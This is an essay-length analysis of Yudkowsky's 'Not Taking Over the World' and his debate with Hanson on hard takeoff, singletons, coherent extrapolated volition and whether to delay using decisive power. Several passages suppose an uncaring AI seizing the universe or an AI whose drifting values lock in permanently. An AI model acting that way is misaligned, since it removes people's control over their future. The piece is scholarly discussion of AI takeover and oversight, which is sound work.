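# Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World": what a Friendly AI should do with decisive power

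## The dispute with Robin Hanson and the question Yudkowsky asked

"Not Taking Over the World" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 15 December 2008. In it he asks his co-blogger, the economist Robin Hanson, what someone given unlimited power could do with it that would not amount to taking over the world. The question arose from Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. He spends most of the essay ruling out excuses and gives no answer of his own.

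The essay came at the end of a month of argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book, with the essay closing the part headed "Conclusion". On the blog, the essay follows up a list of positions that Yudkowsky had posted on 11 December. It comes two days before "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", which began his series on what would make a distant future worth living in. The essay touches on both subjects, how an AI might come to hold enormous power and what anyone should want done with it.

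### Hard takeoff

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon far outstrips everyone else. He reasoned that an AI improving its own design also improves the designer, whereas an engineer who designs a better chip hardly becomes a better engineer. In his formulation, a forecaster who expects capability y to grow over time as some function F(t) should instead write dy/dt = F(y) if capability itself drives the research. If F is exponential, the solution is y = −ln(C − t), with C a constant, which reaches infinity at the finite time t = C. If F is flat or bounded, the feedback produces little improvement, which Yudkowsky used to explain why compilers that optimise their own code have never shown runaway growth.

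Hanson found this unpersuasive. He argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and the combined result is usually plain exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns will predict infinite growth. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system years before anyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having displaced anybody.

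The two also disagreed about the numbers. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, some sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky said he had in mind something more like several years to reach a critical point, then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million before the AI had nanotechnology, and more growth afterward. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) added that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well.

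Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others, and neither persuaded the other. Hanson thought AI systems would improve mainly by accumulating content, the many small useful pieces that a whole industry builds and shares. Twenty deep insights into architecture, each doubling a system's power, would multiply that power by only about a million, which he thought was far from enough. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight, so a small team might find the insights it needed.

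They disagreed much less about what would follow if Yudkowsky was right. Hanson agreed that if takeoff worked as Yudkowsky described, and nobody could prevent other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a Friendly AI.

### The charge of war

Hanson still thought the plan, once stated aloud, was a hostile act. On 5 December he separated two worries that the word "friendly" conflates: whether the winners of a race to build AI will treat the losers decently, and whether the AI will cooperate with its makers or rebel. Yudkowsky replied "without the tiniest trace of hesitation" that the second was his concern, but Hanson kept returning to the first.

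Hanson had already described a "total tech war", in which each side believes the other wants total victory, counts every gain for the other as its own loss, and so refuses to cooperate. The belief is self-fulfilling, because such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. A group that announces a plan to build an AI that will take over the world therefore gives everyone else a reason to attack the group. Hanson thought most people who took the plan seriously would see it as an act of war, however benevolent the AI's promised values were.

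Yudkowsky first defended himself by going through Hanson's definition item by item. In the comments under his *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), he pointed out that he cooperates with the world whenever he shops at a supermarket, that he likes dissent and luxury, and that his project had not stabbed anyone in the throat. Hanson replied that a man who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but it could still look like total war to the ant. If the man has announced his intention and badly underestimated how the ant can retaliate, he is in trouble too. So, Hanson argued, even if no AI could easily take over the world, projects that said they planned to do so "could induce serious and harmful conflict".

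By 9 December Hanson was describing Yudkowsky's vision as a single AI that would be "a God to rule us all". Two days later Yudkowsky denied this at length. He insisted that the programmers must not write their own politics into the machine and that its goals should come from what humanity would want on reflection, a proposal he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Hanson allowed that this might be a superior thing to want, but objected that it was still what Yudkowsky wanted and that many of the people under it would regard the attempt as war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who cuts a pie into three fair shares. He argued that this person acts on a preference for fairness but is still not morally equivalent to someone who grabs the whole pie.

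The pie example is a good answer to the idea that every preference is equally selfish, but it does little to address Hanson's other point, a prediction about how frightened people behave before anything is divided.

### Power, its holder and its permanence

Three terms that don't appear in the essay help separate things that "taking over the world" lumps together. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized some years later, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, whether or not the holder uses it. Yudkowsky had come close to the idea in the debate, when he described an AI with a decisive first-mover advantage choosing between trade, worth 10 units to it, and taking the universe, worth 1,000. He expected an AI with no concern for people to take the universe.

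The result might be a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Yudkowsky's examples include a superintelligence that keeps nanotechnology to itself, a federal world government with its own army, and a kind of galactic operating system whose master account is controlled by an 80% vote of the population, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or even a machine. He added that having the option of becoming a singleton doesn't imply using it, let alone using it to kill or starve anyone. One reader still objected that absolute power terrified him whoever held it, and cited Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts. Yudkowsky replied that Acton's rule is about humans, and that a designer need not put human corruptibility into an AI. The reader also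 worried about the humans who would set it up, and Yudkowsky conceded that this problem was not simple.

*Lock-in* means that some state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, has become practically impossible to change. On 11 December, Yudkowsky described a case in which a carelessly built AI's values drift while it improves itself, then freeze permanently once it learns to modify itself reliably. A singleton makes lock-in easier, but either can occur without the other. Another commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* observed that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonisers once it has left.

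### The thought experiment

"Not Taking Over the World" assumes that a hard takeoff happens and that the AI's builders understand their craft well enough to specify its goals instead of failing automatically. Under those assumptions, Yudkowsky says, "it takes some work" to find a way *not* to take over the world. Whoever sets the goals will have decided, at the least, what the most powerful thing on the planet permits, so even restraint is something that somebody has to choose.

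Yudkowsky then leaves AI out of the scenario and supposes that Hanson himself has unlimited power. He makes the power unlimited because people usually justify their actions by saying they were necessary, and someone with unlimited power never has to do anything.

Self-defence goes first. A ruler with ordinary power can say that he crushed his enemies before they crushed him. Nobody can threaten the holder of unlimited power, so he has no defence if he treats his enemies with anything less than the utmost consideration. The case for watching and restraining possible rebels fails for the same reason: a person who does it anyway, with nothing to fear, is "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". The excuse that one wished to help and was unable to goes as well. What remains is the claim that one *shouldn't* help, and Yudkowsky remarks that this is harder to establish. (It bears on doing nothing at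 all, which he counts as a choice like any other.)

Yudkowsky next supposes that the power works with unlimited precision and no side effects. His example is Fred the Deranged, who wants to spend all day giving himself electric shocks. A legislator can say that a law protecting everyone's liberty must protect Fred's too, because laws aren't precise enough to exclude him. Someone with this power could protect everyone's liberty except Fred's, so anyone who still leaves Fred alone has to say that he ought to be left alone.

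Yudkowsky supposes that the programmers understand consciousness well enough to guarantee that the AI is not sentient and has no interest in itself. This rules out two arguments. One is that any intelligent machine will pursue its own interests, so humanity can only hope to trade with it, much as a weaker country in David Ricardo's economics can gain by trading with one that is better at everything. The other is that humanity has handed its place to a new species and no longer has a say. Under Yudkowsky's supposition, the AI is a tool, and could be a device that just hands people things if that seemed wiser. One may still use the power to create a new kind of person, but this would be a deliberate act that needs its own justification, rather than an unavoidable by-product of building the AI.

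Finally, he lifts the known laws of physics. The holder's only limit is that numbers must be finite, so a shortage of matter, energy or time cannot explain any shortfall. A holder who hands the decision to other people is still responsible for what those people do, and should be able to say how handing it over differs from doing nothing.

### Why "more" is no answer

Yudkowsky illustrates the method with a mistake of his own. When he was young, he thought people should jump at once to the highest intelligence their hardware would support. He reasoned that if smarter is better, becoming as smart as possible as soon as possible must be best. Real hardware limits how smart a mind can become. Then he imagined having infinite computing power. He could always make his mind larger, so "as smart as possible" no longer specified any level of intelligence.

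The same goes for population. A person might say that the great task is to create more people. With unlimited power, he could create a quadrillion of them at a word, or just as easily a quintillion. Yudkowsky pushes this to 3↑↑↑3, in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Adding one more arrow gives a far larger number still. The person must stop at some finite number, but a larger one is always available, so he cannot use "more is better" to decide where to stop.

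So Yudkowsky needs a different kind of reason. He began to ask about "eudaimonic rates of intelligence increase", meaning how fast a mind could grow and still flourish. For populations, he asks what makes a single life worth living. He says an unlimited supply of ice cream made him face the question of what to do with any of it.

The argument is more limited than it may seem. Someone can consistently think that a larger happy population is always better. He has no best option if resources are unlimited, but he has one again if they are limited, so the infinite case cannot prove him wrong about the finite one. It does show that his view is incomplete if "more" was his whole answer. Even someone who wants as many good lives as possible needs some account of what makes a life good, though he can put off giving it almost indefinitely while resources are scarce.

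### Real power is finite

Several readers objected to the premise of infinite power. One complained that it spoils much of the essay and that large but finite power is far harder to think about, because everything Yudkowsky calls an excuse becomes a real choice again. The holder must decide whether to watch for conflict and whether to let others gain power as he did. Another pointed out that an AI with nanotechnology would have only a very powerful means of coercion, and that each increase in control would require more intrusion into people's lives.

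That drawback had already come up two weeks earlier. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky worried about a sadist who owns a private star system and tortures captive minds there, out of anyone's reach. A commenter thought the obvious remedy was for a hundred neighbours to threaten the man with star-powered lasers. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know, since they couldn't detect tortured souls inside a planet from the light it reflects. The commenter suggested that a healthy society could require verifiable accounts of what its members use their resources for. Under unlimited power, only a tyrant who enjoyed monitoring people would do it, but here monitoring is needed to stop an atrocity. Whether it is justified depends on how intrusive the inspections are, how often they are wrong and who carries them out. *Not Taking Over the World* doesn't discuss these questions, because it stipulates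 away all such drawbacks.

Knowledge is another gap. A reader in LessWrong's later rerun of the post doubted that anyone could use omnipotence well without omniscience, since he could not even phrase what he would want the power to do. A commenter on the original post answered a similar complaint by saying that this was the point, because the builders of a Friendly AI would have to choose what to do with absurd amounts of power using ordinary human intelligence. That is a fair reading of the predicament, but it fits awkwardly with the stipulation of unlimited precision. Yudkowsky held in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a single misstep could be fatal, and unlimited precision rules out missteps in execution.

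The method works rather well on a person's values, though. Suppose two people both want a government to watch every AI laboratory, one because he fears that a rival machine could undo everything and the other because he likes to be in charge. In ordinary politics they vote the same way and give the same speeches. If each had unlimited power, the first would no longer need surveillance, but the second would still want it. The example of Fred similarly separates people who value his freedom from those who only distrust blunt laws. The method still relies on what people say they would do, so a would-be tyrant could lie.

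The first person may be right, and that makes policy difficult. If the lead is finite, a rival machine might undo everything, and the later arguments about a single limited act to stop dangerous AI projects start from that fear. How much interference a risk justifies depends on how likely and how harmful the possible outcomes are, and nobody can work that out from a case with no risk.

The thought experiment also doesn't settle Hanson's charge of war, which concerned the period before anyone has the power, when a project announces its aim and the neighbours must decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky's thought experiment begins after that period. Hanson replied under the post by imagining a dozen people standing around a ring of power, any of whom might grab it or kill the one who tried. Yudkowsky told him that this was the wrong question, because the ring was already in his hand.

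## Doing nothing, or waiting before acting

Someone who already has unlimited power might avoid ruling by not using it. Yudkowsky calls this the null action, and it is the first answer his essay considers. He responds with an argument he credits to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. If God wants to prevent evil but can't, he isn't omnipotent. If he can but doesn't want to, he is malevolent. If he both can and wants to, it is hard to see where evil comes from, and if he neither can nor wants to, there is no reason to call him God. Someone with unlimited power can prevent evil, so by this argument he seems malevolent if he does nothing.

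Yudkowsky then quotes Peter Norvig as saying that refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass. The original sentence, from a leading AI textbook Norvig wrote with Stuart Russell, is about refusing to *bet*, and the book edition of the debate corrects the quotation. *Bayesians Say the Cutest Things* (2009), a blog post on probability, gives the passage, in which Russell and Norvig discuss Bruno de Finetti's argument that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. They answer the objection that a sensible person would decline to bet by saying that the bets stand for decisions in general, which nobody can opt out of, and that inaction is a kind of bet too. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the null action is a choice with consequences. It doesn't show that whoever makes the choice is to blame for everything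 that follows, since people can lose a bet without having done anything wrong.

Yudkowsky asks whether someone who does nothing with the power has condemned the dying to death and will be responsible for every sin until the end of time. He answers "yes and no". If someone does nothing because he doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world, Yudkowsky would sigh and tell him that he did the right thing. Murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and altruists would still deserve credit for the help they gave. Yudkowsky also thinks that calling this taking over the world stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The null action therefore meets the condition he set Hanson, and he rejects it only because it wouldn't be the best use of the power.

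Epicurus's God presumably knows what is good, but the person with decisive power in Yudkowsky's essay can carry out any wish exactly and still wish for the wrong thing. The allowance for self-distrust therefore makes sense, because he may want to prevent evil and be unable to do it safely. This is a good reason to wait but a weaker reason to do nothing forever, since he could use a little of his power to improve his judgement.

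He might instead leave the matter to others, but he would still owe Yudkowsky an account of how that differs from the null act. Sometimes it doesn't differ. A holder who lets existing governments carry on as before, with the power locked in a drawer, has done nothing and described it modestly. But if he puts a council in command of the power, he has changed the world a great deal. *So you’ve taken over the world*, an essay addressed to the head of an AI project who has ended up controlling the planet, recommends such a council for the first day. The reader is to choose some of the people he most looks up to and give them a short constitution. They take charge after a month unless he has amended the plan. (Coherent extrapolated volition is a more roundabout way of handing over the decision, to humanity as a whole.)

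### Hanson and the ring

Hanson didn't choose the null action. In his story of the ring of power, he would grab the ring if he thought no deal was possible, someone else was about to take it, and he would use its power better than that person. He would then think very carefully, work out whom to ask for advice, and listen to it. He added that people are biased to overestimate the likelihood of this story because it is very dramatic.

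His comparison with the next person in line also matters for the null action. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody else is trying to take the ring. But an AI project that declines to use a finite lead may leave the choice to the next project, and whether its restraint does any good then depends on who runs that project.

Yudkowsky called taking advice "still something of an evasion" and asked what advice Hanson would give himself, since he seemed dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's plan. Hanson said he wasn't dissatisfied, and that he approved of someone working on such plans even if the chance of needing them was rather small. He objected that if enough people overestimated that chance, the scenario would take too much attention away from other scenarios, as he thought global warming did.

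Yudkowsky asked again, this time what specifically Hanson would tell the economist Tyler Cowen if Cowen acquired the ring and Hanson was one of his advisers. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves" and careful thought before doing anything. He couldn't say what he would conclude, because if he knew, he wouldn't need to think about it. He also asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem appeared, since having an answer ready for an unlikely problem is "very expensive".

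That depends on having time to think after the problem appears. If the builders must fix an AI's goals before they switch it on, they have to do most of the thinking first, but if they can build one that waits for instructions, they can put off much of it. Planning also takes few resources while only a few people do it, and Hanson had already approved of a few people doing it.

Getting good advice may be harder than Hanson's replies suggest. *So you've taken over the world* warns that frightened advisers will tell the holder what he wants to hear, and that even if they are honest, he may prefer comfortable advice. It suggests making some people so secure that he could not destroy them even if he became angry. He would then have to give up some of his power before he could rely on anyone's advice about using the rest.

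### Small steps

The economist James Miller replied to Hanson's call for careful thought, "But about 100 people die every minute!" This objection is easy to answer under the essay's stipulations. Other commenters pointed out that a power holder not bound by physics could bring the dead back, or freeze the world while he decided. If his power were finite, however, people would die during the delay.

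In a later discussion under the post, the commenter Douglas_Reay proposed a middle course between acting at once and doing nothing. Instead of deciding all at once what to turn the universe into, the holder could look for the smallest step with the lowest risk of failing to improve on the present situation. Reay imagines a researcher who gets the ring a year before Google's search engine appears. She asks the AI for a private search engine, of a kind that people could build in 1,000 hours, and tells it to check with her before doing anything outside its sandbox and then to stop and wait. The search engine leaves her slightly better placed to make her next request. Later she might ask for ten ways to raise human intelligence, with the drawbacks of each, and for a list of sensible people who could agree on whom to enhance. The enhanced people would then decide what to do with the universe.

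Another commenter objected that steps nearly always differ in size, so anyone following a rule to choose the smallest one would hardly consider risk. He would choose the least risky step, whatever its size. Reay wanted the extra rule because the person holding the ring would probably misjudge risks, and might think it safe to start by asking for godlike wisdom.

The commenter TheOtherDave raised a more serious difficulty. If the AI can be trusted to give honest advice, with no hidden agenda or unexpected side effects, it isn't clear what the delay gains, but if it can't, small steps may not be cautious enough. Reay answered that the delay gains freedom. He compared choosing to move into the perfect house with being forced into the same house by a well-meaning authority. He also saw delay as insurance against a benevolent AI that understands humanity imperfectly. Small steps offer some protection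 against that kind of AI, because people see the result of each request before they make the next, but much less against an AI that behaves well until someone gives it a big job.

### What a delay costs

Reay then estimated how many people would die during a three-week delay. If 7 billion people live for 70 years each, 100 million die every year, so about 5.8 million would die in three weeks. He supposed that half of humanity would each give up six weeks of life for a share in the decision, and concluded that "it evens out". He didn't show the working, but the two amounts are equal if each death counts as the loss of a full 70-year life. The deaths then add up to 21 billion person-weeks lost, the same as 3.5 billion people giving up six weeks each.

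The calculation overestimates the number of deaths because it assumes the world's population is older than it is. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives 170,000 deaths a day, or about 3.6 million in three weeks. The calculation also relies on a guess about what people want. Reay suggested having the AI spend the first ten minutes, during which 2,000 people would die, looking up how many people feel that way and how strongly.

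TheOtherDave thought Reay had undercounted what people who died during the wait would lose. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of giving people lives of 1,000 years, or 52,000 weeks, and a person has a 1% chance of dying during a six-week wait. That person's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 52,000 = 260 weeks, compared with the six weeks Reay had allowed for.

But 1% is much too high an estimate of an average person's risk of dying in any six weeks. On Reay's own assumptions, the risk is 6 divided by 3,640, or about 0.16%, which lowers the expected loss to about 43 weeks. Using Bostrom's count of deaths, the loss would be about 23 weeks. Both figures are still well above six weeks, so TheOtherDave's objection still holds.

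The average also hides large differences between people. According to Bostrom, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05–0.08% risk of dying each year, so for them the six-week wait means an expected loss of only about two weeks of life. They could reasonably accept that in exchange for a say in the future. TheOtherDave's 1% is roughly right for someone in their mid-eighties. In Bostrom's analysis too, people who are old, sick or poor have the most reason to want superintelligence early, so even a fair vote on how long to wait would set some people's lives against other people's wish to take part.

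### What a mistake costs

The same arithmetic can favour waiting. In TheOtherDave's example, each percentage point on the chance of success is worth 520 weeks to everyone alive. If six weeks of thought raised the chance from 50% to 50.1%, the gain would be 52 weeks, more than the 43 lost to the delay. An irreversible mistake is so harmful that even a slight reduction in its probability justifies a short wait.

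Counting future people makes the stakes larger. Reay imagined humanity living on a million planets for a million years. A 1% chance of making a 1% difference to all that happiness would be 100 million times as important as a year's delay on one planet. TheOtherDave replied that numbers this large can justify haste just as easily. If there is one chance in ten billion that the device for releasing the AI breaks during the six weeks, the expected loss is about a trillion years of good life. He is right that the size of the future alone doesn't show whether to wait. The holder has to judge whether waiting reduces the risk of a permanent mistake by more than it increases the risk of losing the opportunity.

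Bostrom models this choice for people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives them a longer life expectancy than never building it when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold is little help in deciding how soon to launch, because it comes from comparing an immediate launch with never building superintelligence.

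When he assumes that the risk falls as safety work continues, waiting is often better. Roughly, another year of waiting is worthwhile if the work done in that year raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in it. His model uses a death rate of one in forty a year, so at an 80% chance of success, the work must add about two percentage points a year to justify waiting. He expects safety to improve fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself, and more slowly later. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to pause for months or a few years before deployment. If the researchers can run safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

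This is decent support for Hanson's "no sudden moves", at least on a scale of months. The short pauses depend on leaving out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. If civilization could last a billion years, waiting ten million years to make it safe would use up only 1% of the time.

### Keeping people safe in the meantime

Waiting would do much less harm if the AI could protect people while they decided. TheOtherDave wondered whether it should stop all deaths until then, but doubted that anyone should force survival on people who might have refused it. Reay suggested that the AI could make minimal changes, such as eliminating all nuclear bombs and preventing anyone from developing hostile AIs. He wanted to leave the final decision to people wiser than himself, even if he had to make them first. Until then, he would avoid anything irreversible and minimize the risk that something would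 destroy or enslave humanity. He also cared about speed, but less than about safety.

The philosopher Toby Ord has since proposed a similar order for humanity as a whole. *What is existential security* sets out his three phases: reach a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, hold a "long reflection", and only then try to achieve humanity's potential. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites proposals for a reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to millions of years. He argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. People might come to regard a static world as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in that the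 reflection was meant to prevent.

Reay was talking about weeks, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to his plan, but the plan is already far from the null action. The AI would have to disarm governments that want to keep their nuclear weapons. It would also have to know what other laboratories were building and be able to stop them from creating hostile AIs, much as in the later proposals for a pivotal act. Until people reached a decision, the holder would have the only such AI, and no rival could make him honour what they decided.

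## Setting better rules and then withdrawing

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, published four days before he put the question to Hanson, Yudkowsky described the sort of future he would choose. A beneficial superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes when people no longer need it. Yudkowsky called himself strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

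He also used this picture to answer Hanson's phrase about a God to rule us all. He argued that if better background conditions amount to a God, then so do the present ones, under which people grow old and die, and that God is malevolent. But somebody would have chosen the new rules and could have chosen others, which is not true of ageing.

Yudkowsky then said he was not allowed to program any of this into a Friendly AI, because it was only one person's opinion. The AI's goals had to come from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If humanity on reflection wanted a more active guardian, or no AI at all, it should get that. The vanishing AI is therefore his guess about what people would want.

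### How CEV is supposed to work

CEV starts from the difference between what a person decides and what he wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man guesses that it is in box A and decides to ask for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

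The AI would make this kind of correction for everyone, on much harder questions. It would model each person's mind and predict what he would want if he knew more, had longer to think, and were more the person he wished to be. If a man wanted to kill an enemy out of hatred but also wished he could stop hating people, the AI would not count the killing as part of his volition. Finally, it would predict how people's views would have developed if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms his morals in isolation.

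Yudkowsky uses three terms for the difficulties. *Spread* is uncertainty about what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now.

The AI would then look for wishes that people across humanity share. It would consider how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI shouldn't urge everyone to eat cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Where people's wishes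 diverge, it would leave their options open. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, it should shut down safely.

The last step is to apply the procedure to itself. The programmers supply only a first version, and the AI uses it to work out what people would want in its place. The replacement could be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI. On the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that humanity's volition would determine what the AI's code became, rather than being something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy.

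In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky described an early form of the better-rules world under the name "Nice Place to Live". It has a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature and that anyone could learn in a reasonable time. He at first treated this world and the AI's starting procedure as one subject. Two days later he decided to keep the rules out of the procedure, because they were guesses and would be harder to remove later than to add. He then had doubts about his requirements for agreement, because people who must compromise on everything would find it hard to agree to abolish compromise.

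In *All of Wei_Dai2's Comments + Replies*, Wei Dai objected that Yudkowsky scorned researchers who hoped to build intelligence without understanding it, yet planned to leave moral growth to a machine in much the same way. Wei Dai suggested that people should first understand morality well enough to describe it and correct its flaws themselves. Another commenter replied that under CEV something would at least be working to understand how values change. That is a fair distinction, but the programmers would still have to decide what "more the people we wished we were" means in code. Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers.

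### What the AI would leave to people

Yudkowsky returned to the better-rules world a few weeks later, in *Free to Optimize*. His model was the legal principle that courts follow precedent, whose purpose is to make the law predictable so that people can sign contracts and plan their lives. A superintelligence could similarly help people by improving the conditions under which they act, without acting for them.

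He illustrates the difference with money. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If it would have made up any shortfall, you would have ended with $1,000,000 however little you worked, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of it. Now suppose a second AI gives you $1,000,000 and leaves. You earn the same $999,750 and end with $1,999,750. The second AI has given you 4,000 times as much money but interfered less, because every dollar you earned made a difference to the result. A commenter thought it clearer to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard.

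By this standard, an AI could abolish ageing without running anyone's life, since people would still decide what to do with the extra years, but it could not quietly rescue every failing business. Yudkowsky also rejected secret rescues, in which the AI helps after pretending that it won't. People may want real control over their lives, and a convincing illusion wouldn't give them that. He wanted rules that apply equally to everyone, as gravity does, because people would pray to anything that resembled a god, but they don't pray for exceptions to gravity.

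One reader doubted that good rules could be so simple. The law of gravity fits in a short equation, but a rule against torturing captive minds needs something that can recognise minds, captivity and pain. The reader feared that such rules would effectively require intelligence, leaving people in a world controlled by an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. A reply under *Free to Optimize* pointed out that judges' reasoning is complicated too, yet people can predict it because they think in similar ways. This answers the worry about predictability, but it makes the AI's withdrawal harder to explain, because a rule that needs a judge requires the judge to stay.

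Yudkowsky also thought that a good superintelligence would refuse some requests. In late December 2008 he criticised the utopia in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where machines will sell people almost any power, including the power to edit their own minds, and nobody may stop an adult from ruining himself. Yudkowsky had once favoured something very similar. He now thought it cruel to build a world in which one weak moment could destroy a person. He would let people take such risks only through their own efforts. A man who wanted to stimulate his brain's pleasure centres would have to learn the neuroscience and build the equipment, and by then he might have thought better of it. (Fred the Deranged could presumably still give himself shocks if he made the machine.)

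Yudkowsky suggested that a singleton might be justified in prohibiting standard textbooks on the most dangerous knowledge, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. This goes well beyond declining to help, because an AI can refuse to sell surgical kits without watching anybody, but it has to know what two people are doing to stop one from giving the other a textbook. Wei Dai asked why the singleton shouldn't invent new worlds with new sciences to explore, much as players of the online game World of Warcraft study its mechanics. That might preserve the pleasure of discovery, but it wouldn't keep anyone away from dangerous facts about the real world.

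### Hanson's "love" and the missing consent

Hanson had objected that CEV was still what Yudkowsky wanted and that many people would resist it. He argued that even a very abstract goal belongs to somebody, just as a man can love Suzy, or kind, pretty, funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and all of these are still his loves.

In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky replied that "love" suggests a direct liking for something, whereas his aim was to be fair. He gave the example of the pie, and also said that Hanson might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. Another commenter answered that Washington had fought a violent war of secession, helped replace the Articles of Confederation unlawfully, and crushed the farmers of the Whiskey Rebellion. The example supports Hanson's view fairly well, because although Washington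 gave up power, he had also used force to impose the new order on people who rejected it.

Yudkowsky's best argument for CEV's fairness is in the 2004 document. He imagines a man, Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else how to treat such claims, but deletes each adviser's own name from the answer, so nobody can nominate himself and nobody has much reason to nominate Dennis. In another example, al-Qaeda programmers fear that their mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew to do in their position. They can't usefully tell him to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice he could also accept, such as extrapolating the wishes of all humanity. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them.

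This explains why people with opposed values might agree to the same procedure, but they agree only in a thought experiment. Real people could hear the argument and still say no. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would treat that refusal as final, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow a man's volition over the man's own protests. He makes an exception for the AI because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and have an evolved tendency to meddle. But before the AI is running, the public has only the programmers' word that it will do better. Yudkowsky also guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, since they need to invent their own philosophies.

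Yudkowsky would forbid the programmers to adjust a running CEV to suit themselves, but would let them refuse to continue: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first design failed, they should get about three tries in total, because choosing among three options limits their influence over the future to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. These rules seriously restrain favouritism, but the programmers would still appoint the judge, and nobody outside the project would have a veto.

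### Somebody will hate any plan

Unanimous consent is probably impossible. Commenting on the December essay, Billy Brown pointed out that if the holder of unlimited power gives individuals whatever they want, he destroys every collectivist and traditional way of life. If he imposes one utopia, everyone who wanted a different one will hate him. If he intervenes as little as possible, those who wanted more help will hate him.

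A reader objected that he could redesign everyone to be happy with the result. Another replied that Brown's point was about what people would say if they heard the plan beforehand. That seems the right test, since a planner who makes people approve of his plan can't learn from their approval whether it was acceptable.

The commenter PK proposed a market of states, each with its own constitution. People would choose where to live, and each state would receive territory and resources in proportion to its population. A few universal rules, including a right to leave, would override local law. One reply objected that a state able only to expel people would have trouble with anyone who broke its rules and then moved on. The proposal would also upset traditionalists who think their children shouldn't be free to leave. Another commenter had little sympathy for such complaints, arguing that people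 who like queuing for turnips may do so, with simulated neighbours if they want company, but can't demand that real people join them.

Brown is right that someone will hate any plan, but some complaints are stronger than others. A person who dies of a curable disease because the intervention was minimal has lost more than a person who can no longer make his neighbours queue.

### Whether a singleton can withdraw

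An AI that can enforce its rules against everyone is a singleton even if it rarely acts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about how distrust of uncontrolled forces leads people to want one. He discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears both tyranny and ruinous competition and ends up wanting "a Gardener over the entire universe". Carlsmith thinks Alexander accepts a substantial risk that the Gardener will be a Stalin, and that Yudkowsky often seems to do the same. An AI that promises to withdraw is attractive partly because it seems to avoid the choice between tyranny and ruinous competition.

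Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt that anyone can avoid a singleton for long. He asked Hanson how likely humanity was to end up as a singleton eventually, even without a hard takeoff. He argued that competition is likely to be unstable, whereas a singleton is stable by definition, so competition can turn into a singleton but not the reverse.

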